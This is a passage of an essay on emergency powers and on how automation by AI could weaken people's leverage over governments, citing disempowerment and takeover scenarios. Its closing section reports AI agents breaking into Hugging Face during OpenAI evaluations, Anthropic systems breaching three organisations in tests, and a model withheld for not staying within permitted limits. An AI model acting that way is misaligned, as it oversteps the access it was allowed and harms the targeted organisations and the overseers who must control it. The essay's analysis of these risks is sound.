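Many of the special powers lapsed. New Zealand's national emergency ended after seven weeks, and most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022. Hungary's government gave up its first set of powers in June 2020, declared another emergency that autumn, and replaced it with a new one in May 2022, citing the war in Ukraine.

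### America's permanent emergencies

*The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) notes that many constitutions let a leader suspend rights, whereas American presidents get their emergency powers mainly from Congress. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was supposed to keep the use of these powers temporary. Before it passed, according to the Cato Institute, a Senate committee was appalled to find four emergencies still in force. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that at least 30 were in force in February 2019.

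The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. At least 47 were then in force, or up to 54 counting orders that mainly extend or amend others. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, during the hostage crisis in Iran. Half of the 47 were more than eleven years old, and twelve were more than twenty. A second emergency over Iran dates from 1995, and the Trump administration (2026) renewed it separately.

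Most of these emergencies freeze foreigners' assets or restrict trade, so their number is a poor measure of Americans' daily freedom. But a declaration can give the president more than 120 special powers, according to Axios' *Trump's United States of Emergency* (2025), and the president does not have to prove a specific threat.

Congress meant to place two limits on emergencies. The first let majorities in both chambers end one without the president's agreement, until the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983. Congress now needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a president who refuses, so he can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they fell short of two-thirds. The second limit was that each emergency would expire after a year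 unless the president renewed it, but presidents simply renew them, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from a watchdog group, says Congress has effectively ended only one. The Brennan Center's list shows a joint resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023.

Presidents used to reserve most emergency powers outside the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for real crises. Diamond (2026) calculates in *One Emergency After Another* that Trump's second administration is issuing orders under these powers at six and a half times the average rate for presidential terms since 2000. The count covers orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency", so it partly measures rhetoric. Diamond also writes as an advocate for courts restraining the president. His best example is the energy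 emergency that Trump declared on his first day back in office. Agencies used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews, while the administration tried to stop new wind farms, which a government truly short of energy would be unlikely to do.

Courts have been a stronger check than Congress. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that Trump had exceeded his authority by using IEEPA to impose tariffs of unlimited duration. Judge Richard Taranto dissented, calling the law an "eyes-open congressional grant of broad emergency authority", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling*. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise any tariffs, as National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs* (2026) reported. According to a summary by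 the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the central reason was that a power to regulate imports does not necessarily include the power to tax them, which belongs to Congress.

The ruling barred one use of emergency powers but did not end any emergency. The government had already collected more than $130 billion in tariffs, and it imposed replacement tariffs under another law within hours, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That law allows tariffs of up to 15 per cent for 150 days unless Congress extends them. A month after losing in court, Trump renewed the emergency over trade deficits for another year.

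### Rules for ending an emergency

The important question about any time limit is who can extend it.

| | First term | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | Up to six months | Nobody, by custom |
| US national emergency | One year | The president |
| South African state of emergency | 21 days | A majority of the National Assembly, then 60 per cent |
| Ackerman's proposal | One or two weeks | A majority of the legislature, then 60, 70 and 80 per cent |

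In the Roman republic, a consul named a dictator for a particular task and for at most six months, usually on the Senate's advice, so the person who declared the emergency was not the one who received the powers. Romans appointed dozens of dictators between about 500 and 202 BC, and the surviving accounts, written much later, mention none who refused to step down. But the six-month limit worked only while dictators lacked soldiers who would help them break it. After the office had been out of use for 120 years, Sulla took Rome with an army that depended on him for its rewards, and in 82 BC he revived the dictatorship without a time limit. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

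Modern legislatures use sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. These clauses often fail to end laws when renewal is easy. Britain brought back income tax in 1842 for three years. The tax still formally expires every April, and Parliament renews it every year. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. The sunset clause in Britain's Coronavirus Act worked better, though ministers had imposed most lockdown rules in England under a 1984 public health law that had no expiry date.

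The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter rule in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The government could act alone for a week or two, and a simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for about two months. Each further two-month extension would need a larger majority, first 60 per cent, then 70, then 80. Hungary's law of March 2020 passed by 137 votes to 53 in a parliament of 199 members. If the thresholds applied to all members, the same 137 could have kept the emergency going for four to five months, but would have fallen just short of the 70 per cent needed to extend it again.

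South Africa's constitution has a milder version of this rule, but the government avoided it during the pandemic by declaring a "state of disaster" instead of a state of emergency. An ordinary law let a minister extend the state of disaster a month at a time, and it lasted more than two years. Ackerman designed his rule for terrorist attacks, where the shock is short, and it is riskier when a real danger lasts. By the fourth extension, just over a fifth of legislators could end a government's powers in the middle of a war, or demand favours for not doing so.

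South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it, a kind of check that the US Congress lost in 1983. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, and soldiers went to the assembly building. Hobbes's sovereign assembly could not have met if soldiers had barred the doors. Citizens gathered outside, some members climbed the fences, and the 190 members present, out of 300, voted unanimously to end martial law about two and a half hours after the declaration. Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn. The rule mattered, but the outcome also depended on people who remembered military government and came out at night to oppose martial law, and on soldiers who did not use all the force they had.

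### When people fear the powers more than the danger

Misusing emergency powers can also leave a society with too few of them later. Japan's postwar constitution has no emergency clause, partly because earlier governments misused such powers. When the prime minister declared a COVID-19 emergency in April 2020 under an ordinary law, officials could ask most people to stay at home but could not punish them for going out. Most complied anyway, and Japan had far fewer COVID-19 deaths per person than most rich countries. Voluntary cooperation can sometimes replace compulsion, but it would be less useful against a danger that required people to hand over factories or fight.

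In the United States, the pandemic led legislators in at least 26 states to pass laws by September 2021 that permanently weakened public health powers. Ohio's legislature, for example, gave itself the power to cancel health orders. Some of these laws restored a check on governors that had been missing for a year. Others took away measures that officials may need against a deadlier virus, when there may be no time to pass a new law.

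A society can lose latent control in two ways. If leaders keep emergency powers after the danger has passed, the government can still act, but the public has less say in what it does. If people come to expect leaders to keep these powers, they may refuse to grant them or ignore orders in the next real emergency. A time limit that the leader cannot extend alone makes the powers harder to keep and gives people less reason to resist them. The limit works only if legislators, judges and enough ordinary citizens are prepared to enforce it against a government that says the danger has not passed.

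## What would automation do to societies' capacity to mobilize?

Citizens can hold a government to a time limit on its emergency powers partly because the government needs their cooperation. It cannot fight, tax or rule for long if enough soldiers, workers and officials refuse to take part. AI and robots might one day do much of these people's work. A government could then do more in an emergency than any has done before, with far fewer people.

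### What governments have needed from people

Past mobilizations drew on people's labour, military service, taxes and compliance, and on the judgment of people such as the Soviet managers who moved factories without waiting for orders. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, most people could stay at home only because nurses, drivers and shop workers kept going to work. No government has had enough police to watch every household, so rationing and lockdowns relied on people mostly obeying when nobody was watching.

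Some scholars think this need gave ordinary people leverage. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that rulers who wanted armies had to get men, food and money from people who could hide, resist or revolt, so the rulers had to bargain. Some of their concessions, such as parliaments with a say over taxes, outlasted the wars. The political scientist Margaret Levi argued in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) that most people pay taxes without being forced to, as long as they think the government keeps its side of the bargain and other people are paying too.

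Mass armies should have increased this leverage. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures for thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. These are their averages for years in which the powers were at war:

| Century | Size of armed forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
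| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Onorato and colleagues credit the railway with making mass armies possible. Earlier armies fed themselves largely from the land they marched across, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Trains could supply an army of that size with food and ammunition. Once large armies were feasible, governments had a reason to conscript the middle classes as well as the poor. In 1868 Austria stopped letting the wealthy avoid service, followed by Russia in 1874 and France in 1905. From about 1970, guided missiles let armed forces strike from a distance with fewer soldiers.

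The statistics fit this account. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in war, and shrank after 1970. Causation could run the other way if governments built railways because they expected war, but Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that such governments usually took control of existing lines without laying more track. They have no similar check for missiles. They also find no general jump in army size after the French Revolution of 1789, although many historians trace the mass army to its idea of a "nation in arms". Eloranta and Hoffman, in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, still hold that the wars of the Revolution and Napoleon changed the nature of warfare. Both views may be partly right, because railways were associated with larger armies especially where nationalism was strong.

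None of this shows that mass armies won people rights, and the timing of voting reforms is mixed evidence for it. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, during the First World War, and the United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men for Vietnam. But Prussia adopted universal conscription in 1813 and kept a voting system that favoured the rich until 1918, and women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without having to fight for their country. When a government needs people, they seem to gain an opportunity to make demands, but they can use it only if they are organised.

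Numbers may also matter less than how hard the fighters are to replace. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, argues that gunpowder shifted power from armoured horsemen to ordinary people, and that smart weapons could shift it back. One commenter objects that pikes, longbows and guns had beaten cavalry by about 1500, centuries before most countries became democracies. Others point out that Athens, an early democracy, depended on skilled rowers and well-trained infantry. Untrained peasants with muskets were numerous, but a ruler could replace them more easily.

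### How people could stop being needed

The worry about AI is that it could replace people in every one of these roles at about the same time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the argument in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
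3. If the systems come to rely on AI instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some of the systems already reward harmful behaviour, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Influence lost in one system makes it harder to keep in the others. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying against rules that would protect them.
6. In the end people may be unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently.

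Competition could bring this about without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power. A firm that keeps people in every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a state that does so may fall behind its enemies. Murphy's argument about competition applies here, except that this technology replaces the people who adopt it.

Automation would weaken strikes and refusals to obey orders. An employer who can run the factory without its staff loses little when they walk out, and a general with autonomous weapons need not worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. Automation would also weaken voting, though less visibly. A president who loses an election usually leaves office because officials, soldiers and taxpayers would otherwise stop obeying. If machines did these people's work, the result would still be legally binding, but a losing president would have less to fear from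 ignoring it.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is open to question. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work and no military service, yet governments spend roughly 8 per cent of national income on their pensions. The United States ended its draft in 1973, and nobody lost the vote as a result. In both cases, people kept their influence after the state stopped needing a particular service from them.

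Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these governments still depended on the population as a whole. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire, and Americans still paid taxes after the army stopped drafting them. No modern state has stopped needing nearly everyone, so there is no direct historical test of what would happen if one did.

### The comparison with oil states

Countries that depend on oil revenue come closest to such a test. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies invest in people because people bring in revenue and can threaten their power. The "intelligence curse" is the loss of this incentive when the revenue comes from AI. The name echoes the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with abundant oil or minerals to do worse than others. A government that gets its income from oil has less reason to build schools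 that would increase what its citizens can pay in tax.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If the share from AI companies and their corporate customers rose towards those levels, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

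Revenue alone matters less than this suggests. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had just over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, argue that oil-rich autocrats share their wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. AI could be worse than oil in this respect because it might also help a ruler detect and defeat a revolt.

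Researchers have also disputed whether oil harms democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies covered too few years and mistook other differences between countries for effects of oil. With data going back to 1800, they found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they judged that only eight might have been worse off politically as a result.

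*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that the relationship between oil and democratization depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, authoritarian countries with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. Haber and Menaldo took it as a good sign that most oil states had become somewhat more democratic over time, but other countries had improved much more, so the oil states' progress doesn't show that oil was harmless.

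Andersen and Ross think the change came when governments gained control of oil profits. Until the late 1960s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s those countries nationalised their oil industries or renegotiated the contracts. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that AI would affect countries differently. A government with large AI companies to tax might come to resemble an oil state. A government without any could lose the income tax its workers pay and gain little in return. It would still need its citizens but, like many poor countries in 2020, would have less money to protect them in an emergency.

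The evidence is also more about how long autocracies last than about whether democracies fail. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), a research review, finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. Norway shows that a democracy can do well with oil. It had been a stable democracy with capable, honest officials for more than sixty years before it found any, and it saved much of the income in a public fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic avoided the harm.

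Norway is therefore good evidence that strong institutions can survive a large income that does not come from citizens' work, but weaker evidence that they could survive if that work were not needed at all. About 70 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still run the country's hospitals, courts and army. Oil replaced part of the tax base, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear a technology that would replace taxpayers, tax inspectors and soldiers.

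### More power from fewer people

Automation would affect latent control in two separate ways. It could increase what a society can do in an emergency, and it could reduce the number of people who have to agree.

Suppose a country fights a war using ten million workers in its war industries and five million soldiers. A generation later, AI and robots can do 80 per cent of both kinds of work. The same effort now takes two million workers and one million soldiers. The other twelve million people can keep growing food, building houses and looking after the sick, so civilians give up much less than they did in the Second World War. Or, with enough machines, the country could put all fifteen million people to work alongside them in the same proportions and make five times the effort.

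Suppose the war effort stalls if a quarter of the people in it refuse to continue. Before automation, stalling it took 3.75 million people, and afterwards it takes 750,000. Those who still have jobs in the war effort may have gained leverage, because each is harder to do without and, as Olson argued, smaller groups find it easier to organise. For example, during a long shutdown of the American government in January 2019, ten absences among air traffic controllers at two control centres were enough to delay flights around New York, and the shutdown ended that day. The other twelve million people can protest, but they can no longer stop the war effort by staying at home.

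The remaining workers' leverage may not last either. If the machines could do the jobs people still held and raise their output by an eighth, they could replace the work lost in a strike by half the remaining workers.

The effects differ across the five conditions:

| | The government's ability to fight the war | The public's ability to stop or redirect it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the danger | AI can analyse more information, faster | Fewer people see the war effort from the inside |
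| Expecting others to act | Three million people have to trust one another, not fifteen million | A protest needs as much trust as before, and surveillance may make it riskier |
| A way to decide | Leaders can carry out a decision that few people support | Elections and courts remain, but fewer people can back them by refusing to work |
| Resources and cooperation | Output is much larger, but it depends on chips, electricity and software | Most people have no work to withhold |
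| Enough time | Retraining software may take days, while training a soldier takes months | Leaders may finish before a legislature can meet |

The gains in the middle column depend on the machines working when they are needed. An enemy would attack the power stations and data centres first, and one software fault could stop thousands of factories at once. Such a capacity would be finkish, meaning that it would be liable to disappear in the emergency that called for it. It would also take years to build, because it would need new power stations and chip factories. Keeping some people trained to run factories by hand would make a country's economy less efficient in peacetime but more dependable in war.

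In a pandemic, robots could deliver food and stock shelves, so fewer essential workers would have to risk infection. But as long as the response requires millions of people to change what they do, such as by staying at home, the government still needs their trust or some means of forcing them.

### How far has replacement gone?

Nothing in the present economy resembles the 80 per cent in the example. Workers have received around 60 per cent of America's national income for over a century, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite. In October 2025 researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reported that the mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than in earlier periods of new technology. Governments in rich countries still get nearly half their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions.

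There are early signs of change in junior jobs. Drago and Laine predicted that companies would first hire fewer junior staff, because this saves money without dismissals, and then automate progressively more senior jobs. In 2025, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in American payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by more than a tenth in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held up. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology firms may explain part of the difference, but the pattern matches the first stage that Drago and Laine predicted.

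Today's employment figures may also be a poor guide to the next few years. Early in 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that the length of task these systems could complete was doubling every seven months. In 2026 METR put the recent doubling time at about three months, and Britain's AI Security Institute put it at about four. These tests mostly use software tasks with clear answers, so the results are more relevant to programmers than to nurses or electricians. Firms also take time to reorganise around a new tool, and customers, unions and regulators can slow them down.

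In public administration, AI has mainly helped officials rather than replaced them. In a British trial reported in June 2025, 20,000 civil servants who used an AI assistant said it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 per cent of their working time. A separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade found no clear evidence that such savings had made staff more productive. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister gave an AI system the title of minister for public procurement and said it would keep bribery out of government contracts. Human ministers still answer for the decisions, but governments may want to go further because software does not take bribes or form rival factions.

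Armed forces have changed more. In December 2024 Ukrainian troops attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with drones and remotely operated ground vehicles instead of infantry. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* treats the war as a demonstration of what drones do to soldiers with rifles. Yet people still pilot, supply and repair most of these machines, and Ukraine, with about 880,000 people in its armed forces at the start of 2025, was struggling to find more. Governments preparing for war also seem to expect to need people. In December 2025 Germany's parliament passed a military service law to help raise the number of active soldiers from about 180,000 to 260,000 by 2035.

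The evidence so far therefore supports the claim that AI can replace some kinds of work, but not that people have lost their leverage because of it. Whether people would notice such a loss in time to resist it is a separate question.

### What might preserve people's influence

Laws and property rights could protect people even after their work lost its value, because institutions change slowly and those who benefit from them defend them. Drago and Laine accept that culture and government can resist economic incentives for a long time, though they expect incentives to win in the long run. A shareholder receives dividends without working, and a court can order a government to pay what it owes to someone it does not need. But courts rely on officials to carry out their orders, so people's legal rights are only as secure as their influence over those officials.

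Spreading ownership would give everyone a direct claim on what the machines produce. If Norway spent 3 per cent of its public fund each year, it would spend about $9,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine worry that a state which taxed AI companies to support its people could fall behind states that did not. But the tax might not have to be large. If automation tripled national output, a tenth of the new total would give everybody 30 per cent of the old average income. The money would probably be available, and the difficulty would be making sure that people kept getting it.

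Kulveit and colleagues see a further problem when the money passes through the state. A government that relies on taxes needs productive citizens, but this dependence is reversed when citizens live on state payments. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to reduce a budget deficit. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year, though Alaskans could still vote against the governor. Shares that people hold directly would be harder to take away, but even these might not preserve their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats, who started out owning most of the wealth, lost power to industrialists. Many aristocrats stayed rich, so the example shows how owners can lose influence without becoming poor.

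AI might also help people act together. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests in negotiations too fast or complicated for them to follow, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. Such tools might let citizens find out how many others would join a boycott or accept a tax, and correct mistakes like those people made about one another in the climate survey. They could strengthen latent control in large populations, where people now find it hardest to coordinate. Drago and Laine doubt that these tools will arrive before AI replaces much human labour. People would also need assurance that the company or government running the tools was not using them to identify organisers.

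All these protections are weaker if a ruler can enforce his will without other people. Commenters on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* disagree about whether machines could make that possible. One argues that no number of robots can protect mines and factories from a hostile population unless the ruler is prepared to kill or expel them, so every government will still need some consent. Another replies that the outcome may depend on whether the ruler is willing to do that. Human soldiers have often been unwilling to use such force, and those sent to South Korea's National Assembly in 2024 held back.

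The effect may depend on who can obtain the weapons. Drago and Laine cite an ancient parallel from MacInnes and colleagues (2024). Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot warriors could dominate the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm large numbers of infantry, and power became less concentrated. Cheap drones that a small workshop can build might spread power as iron did, while weapons that need an enormous data centre would be more likely to concentrate it.

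A rule that people must remain in the chain of command for police and soldiers would protect much less than a ban on automating work, but it would restrict the economy much less. Most of the economy could automate, and a government would still have to persuade people to use force for it. The rule would be hardest to keep in wartime, when a country that insisted on human decisions might lose to an enemy that did not. Governments could reduce that pressure by setting separate rules for policing at home and war abroad, since a police force does not have to act faster than a foreign army.

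## Would people notice and resist a gradual loss of control to AI?

If automation weakened people's leverage slowly, they would have years to object. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", and most of their reasons are about why people might fail to stop the process, not why they might fail to notice it.

### Why people might fail to stop it

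Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, culture and the state can spread harm, though people might hope they would keep it in check. Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both the law and attitudes to smoking. Companies that replace people with AI could use their profits to influence law and public opinion too.

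Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose people fear that AI-generated news and entertainment are manipulating people, and ask their government to regulate them. Officials then gain power over what citizens see and say, which makes the government harder to hold to account. If voters instead get more power over the government, anyone who can manipulate voters gains influence too. Both remedies make people rely more on institutions that have their own reasons to depend on AI.

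Kulveit and colleagues also give reasons why people might not notice the loss of control. People may overlook the influence they get from being needed, because nobody has seen a society without it. The loss might also come with rising incomes, less crime and better public services, while elections carried on as before. People would then have to object to a change that was going well by most of the measures they follow.

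The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to distrust those measures in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals people can measure quickly. For example, reported crime is easier to reduce than actual crime, so a police force that used AI to improve its figures might end up suppressing complaints. This would be like adjusting the gauge in the town behind the levee so that it always showed a low river.

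Christiano therefore warns that "there may not be any discrete point where consensus recognizes" the failure. Experts would disagree in good faith, because people really would be getting richer for a while. Many others would sense that something was wrong and support populist reforms, but he expects these to be poorly directed. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals, which fits Murphy's argument about competition.

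Christiano's warning describes what might happen if people fail to make AI reliably do what they intend, though he thought they would probably succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. In the comments on his post, Carl Shulman objected that a partial loss of control would not last. He argued that people would repair the damage if they still had fairly trustworthy AI to help them, and would otherwise soon lose nearly everything. Christiano accepted that the slow phase might look brief to an onlooker. If it lasted only a year or two, the main obstacle to resistance would be lack of time rather than people's tendency to get used to slow change.

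In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock brings it down. In her hypothetical scenario, set in 2040, criminals break into household devices, AI-generated falsehoods crowd out public debate, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society sometimes partly recovers from one of these harms, but it becomes more fragile over time.

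People would notice many of the events in this scenario, but they would have difficulty recognising the combined effect and knowing how much more society could withstand. Kasirzadeh leaves it to other researchers to locate the critical threshold. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, cooperation collapsed when players knew about a danger but not how much they had to do to avoid it, so uncertainty about the threshold could be a serious obstacle to cooperation even if everyone was worried.

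### Losing the ability to object

People who rely on AI may also lose the skills they would need to overrule it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, expresses this idea in an equation:

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ × (1 − *δD*ₜ − *α*)

Here *C* is people's capacity to challenge and change AI recommendations, and *D* is the share of decisions made without human deliberation. Delegation reduces capacity at the rate *δ*, which Sahoo sets at 8 per cent a year. In years when people don't exercise their capacity, it falls by a further *α*, or 9 per cent. If AI makes every decision and people never practise, capacity falls by 17 per cent a year. Half is gone in less than four years, and about 6 per cent remains after fifteen.

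Sahoo estimates that recovery becomes infeasible after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years with other plausible rates. Giving people formal ways to contest decisions delays that point to 25 to 35 years but does not prevent it.

However, the equation largely assumes this result. Both terms subtract, so capacity can fall or stay level but never grow, whereas real institutions train new staff and revive old skills. In the worst case, a society would have to add back about a fifth of its remaining capacity each year to keep it level. That would be expensive, but nothing in the equation suggests it is impossible.

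Sahoo's historical evidence is also weak. He reports that American federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. AI did not make those budget decisions, so the fall could show at most that crises draw money away from prevention. He also says prevention made up about 86 per cent of all federal spending in 2007, which cannot be right, because the government spent more than $2.5 trillion that year.

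The worry is still reasonable. Like the residents who came to rely on an automated floodgate, a legislature that always accepts AI advice might forget how to write a budget. Sahoo proposes protected funding for prevention and a requirement that people deliberate over some important decisions themselves, even if this is slower. These proposals make sense whether or not his timetable is right. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system. A society that keeps both still has latent control, even though it exercises less control day to day.

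### Jedlička's reply

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios, mainly those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, treat people as onlookers. He says they describe feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, regulation and changes of mind. In his view, the scenarios are too close to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow.

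He identifies several processes that could change the course of events:

- People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. If workers blame AI for their redundancies, they may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause.
- Those who feel harmed may organise, and so may those who depend on the AI industry. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".
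- Early decisions are hard to reverse. Britain settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks by law in 1846, and choices about AI made now may last as long.
- Countries have different institutions. The European Union may protect workers better than the United States does, and China's government has tighter control over companies, so AI may spread at different speeds.
- Personal relationships with AI may pull people in opposite directions. In one study that Jedlička cites, young children formed bonds with robots within days. Other people may resist a system that seems to restrict their freedom.

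These processes could begin before AI becomes very powerful. Jedlička distinguishes the "technological singularity", a hypothesized threshold in AI development, from a "social singularity", a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect that threshold. A prediction that AI will take control could therefore turn out to be false because it led people to prevent that outcome. Schubert similarly argued that forecasters underestimate how people will react to danger.

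Jedlička's historical examples are less encouraging than his theory. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived. The Luddites noticed the threat to their livelihoods and resisted it together, but Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the textile industry went on mechanising.

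Jedlička also concedes that a failed revolt could strengthen the people in power for decades, and that societies that escaped earlier technological traps may have been lucky. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. By then, automated police and soldiers might be able to suppress it, and he gives little reason to think they could not.

He is right that conflict is likely and that it gets too little attention in the gradual scenarios. But conflict doesn't show that people are in control, because a frightened government might automate its police faster, and two countries that expected powerful AI might race to build it first. Resistance would protect people's influence only if it aimed at the right target and came while employers and governments still needed them. Expectation matters because it could lead people to resist earlier, while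 they still have that leverage.

### How people responded in 2026

The events of 2026 provide a partial test. In July, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was evaluating AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Later that month Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its systems had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Further incidents at OpenAI came to light in September.

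| Date | Response | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks | OpenAI, by its own choice |
| 31 August | Anthropic said it had paused some riskier training for several weeks | Anthropic, by its own choice |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development | Nobody, though Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators |
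| By 25 September | OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models | OpenAI, by its own choice |
| 25 September | The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, and further talks | Nobody had to slow down |
| 29 September | Six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors | Nobody, because the accord is voluntary |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Large AI developers, by law |

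The companies made real sacrifices when they paused. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in internal tests. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. In February, as Semafor reported, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

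Employees in the industry also backed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Like Amodei's essay, it can change what people expect of one another, but it doesn't bind any company.

The binding state laws predate the summer's incidents. California's governor signed a law on advanced AI in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. This supports Jedlička, because legislators acted on dangers they expected. But the laws are modest. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and by August 2026 OpenAI was reportedly taking in more than $40 billion a year, or $1 million about every thirteen minutes.

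Elsewhere, binding rules were weakened or not introduced. In late July, an amendment postponed the European Union's main duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported. The British government's September update listed no bill on the most advanced AI. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press.

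Evidence up to early October 2026 suggests that the responses met some of the five conditions much better than others. People noticed the incidents, though not always promptly. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic's breaches dated back to April, but it did not disclose them until 30 July.

The companies had some reason to expect restraint from one another, but a company that slowed down could not be confident that its rivals would do the same. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with Amodei's call and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced a new leading model the following week.

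Each company could decide for itself within days or weeks, but nobody had used a procedure that could bind all of them to a common pace. Stopping a training run takes few people, so resources were not the obstacle to a pause. It mainly required cooperation from a small number of executives and investors. The responses consisted almost entirely of coordination among elites. Whether they came in time depends on how quickly AI improves, which nobody knows.

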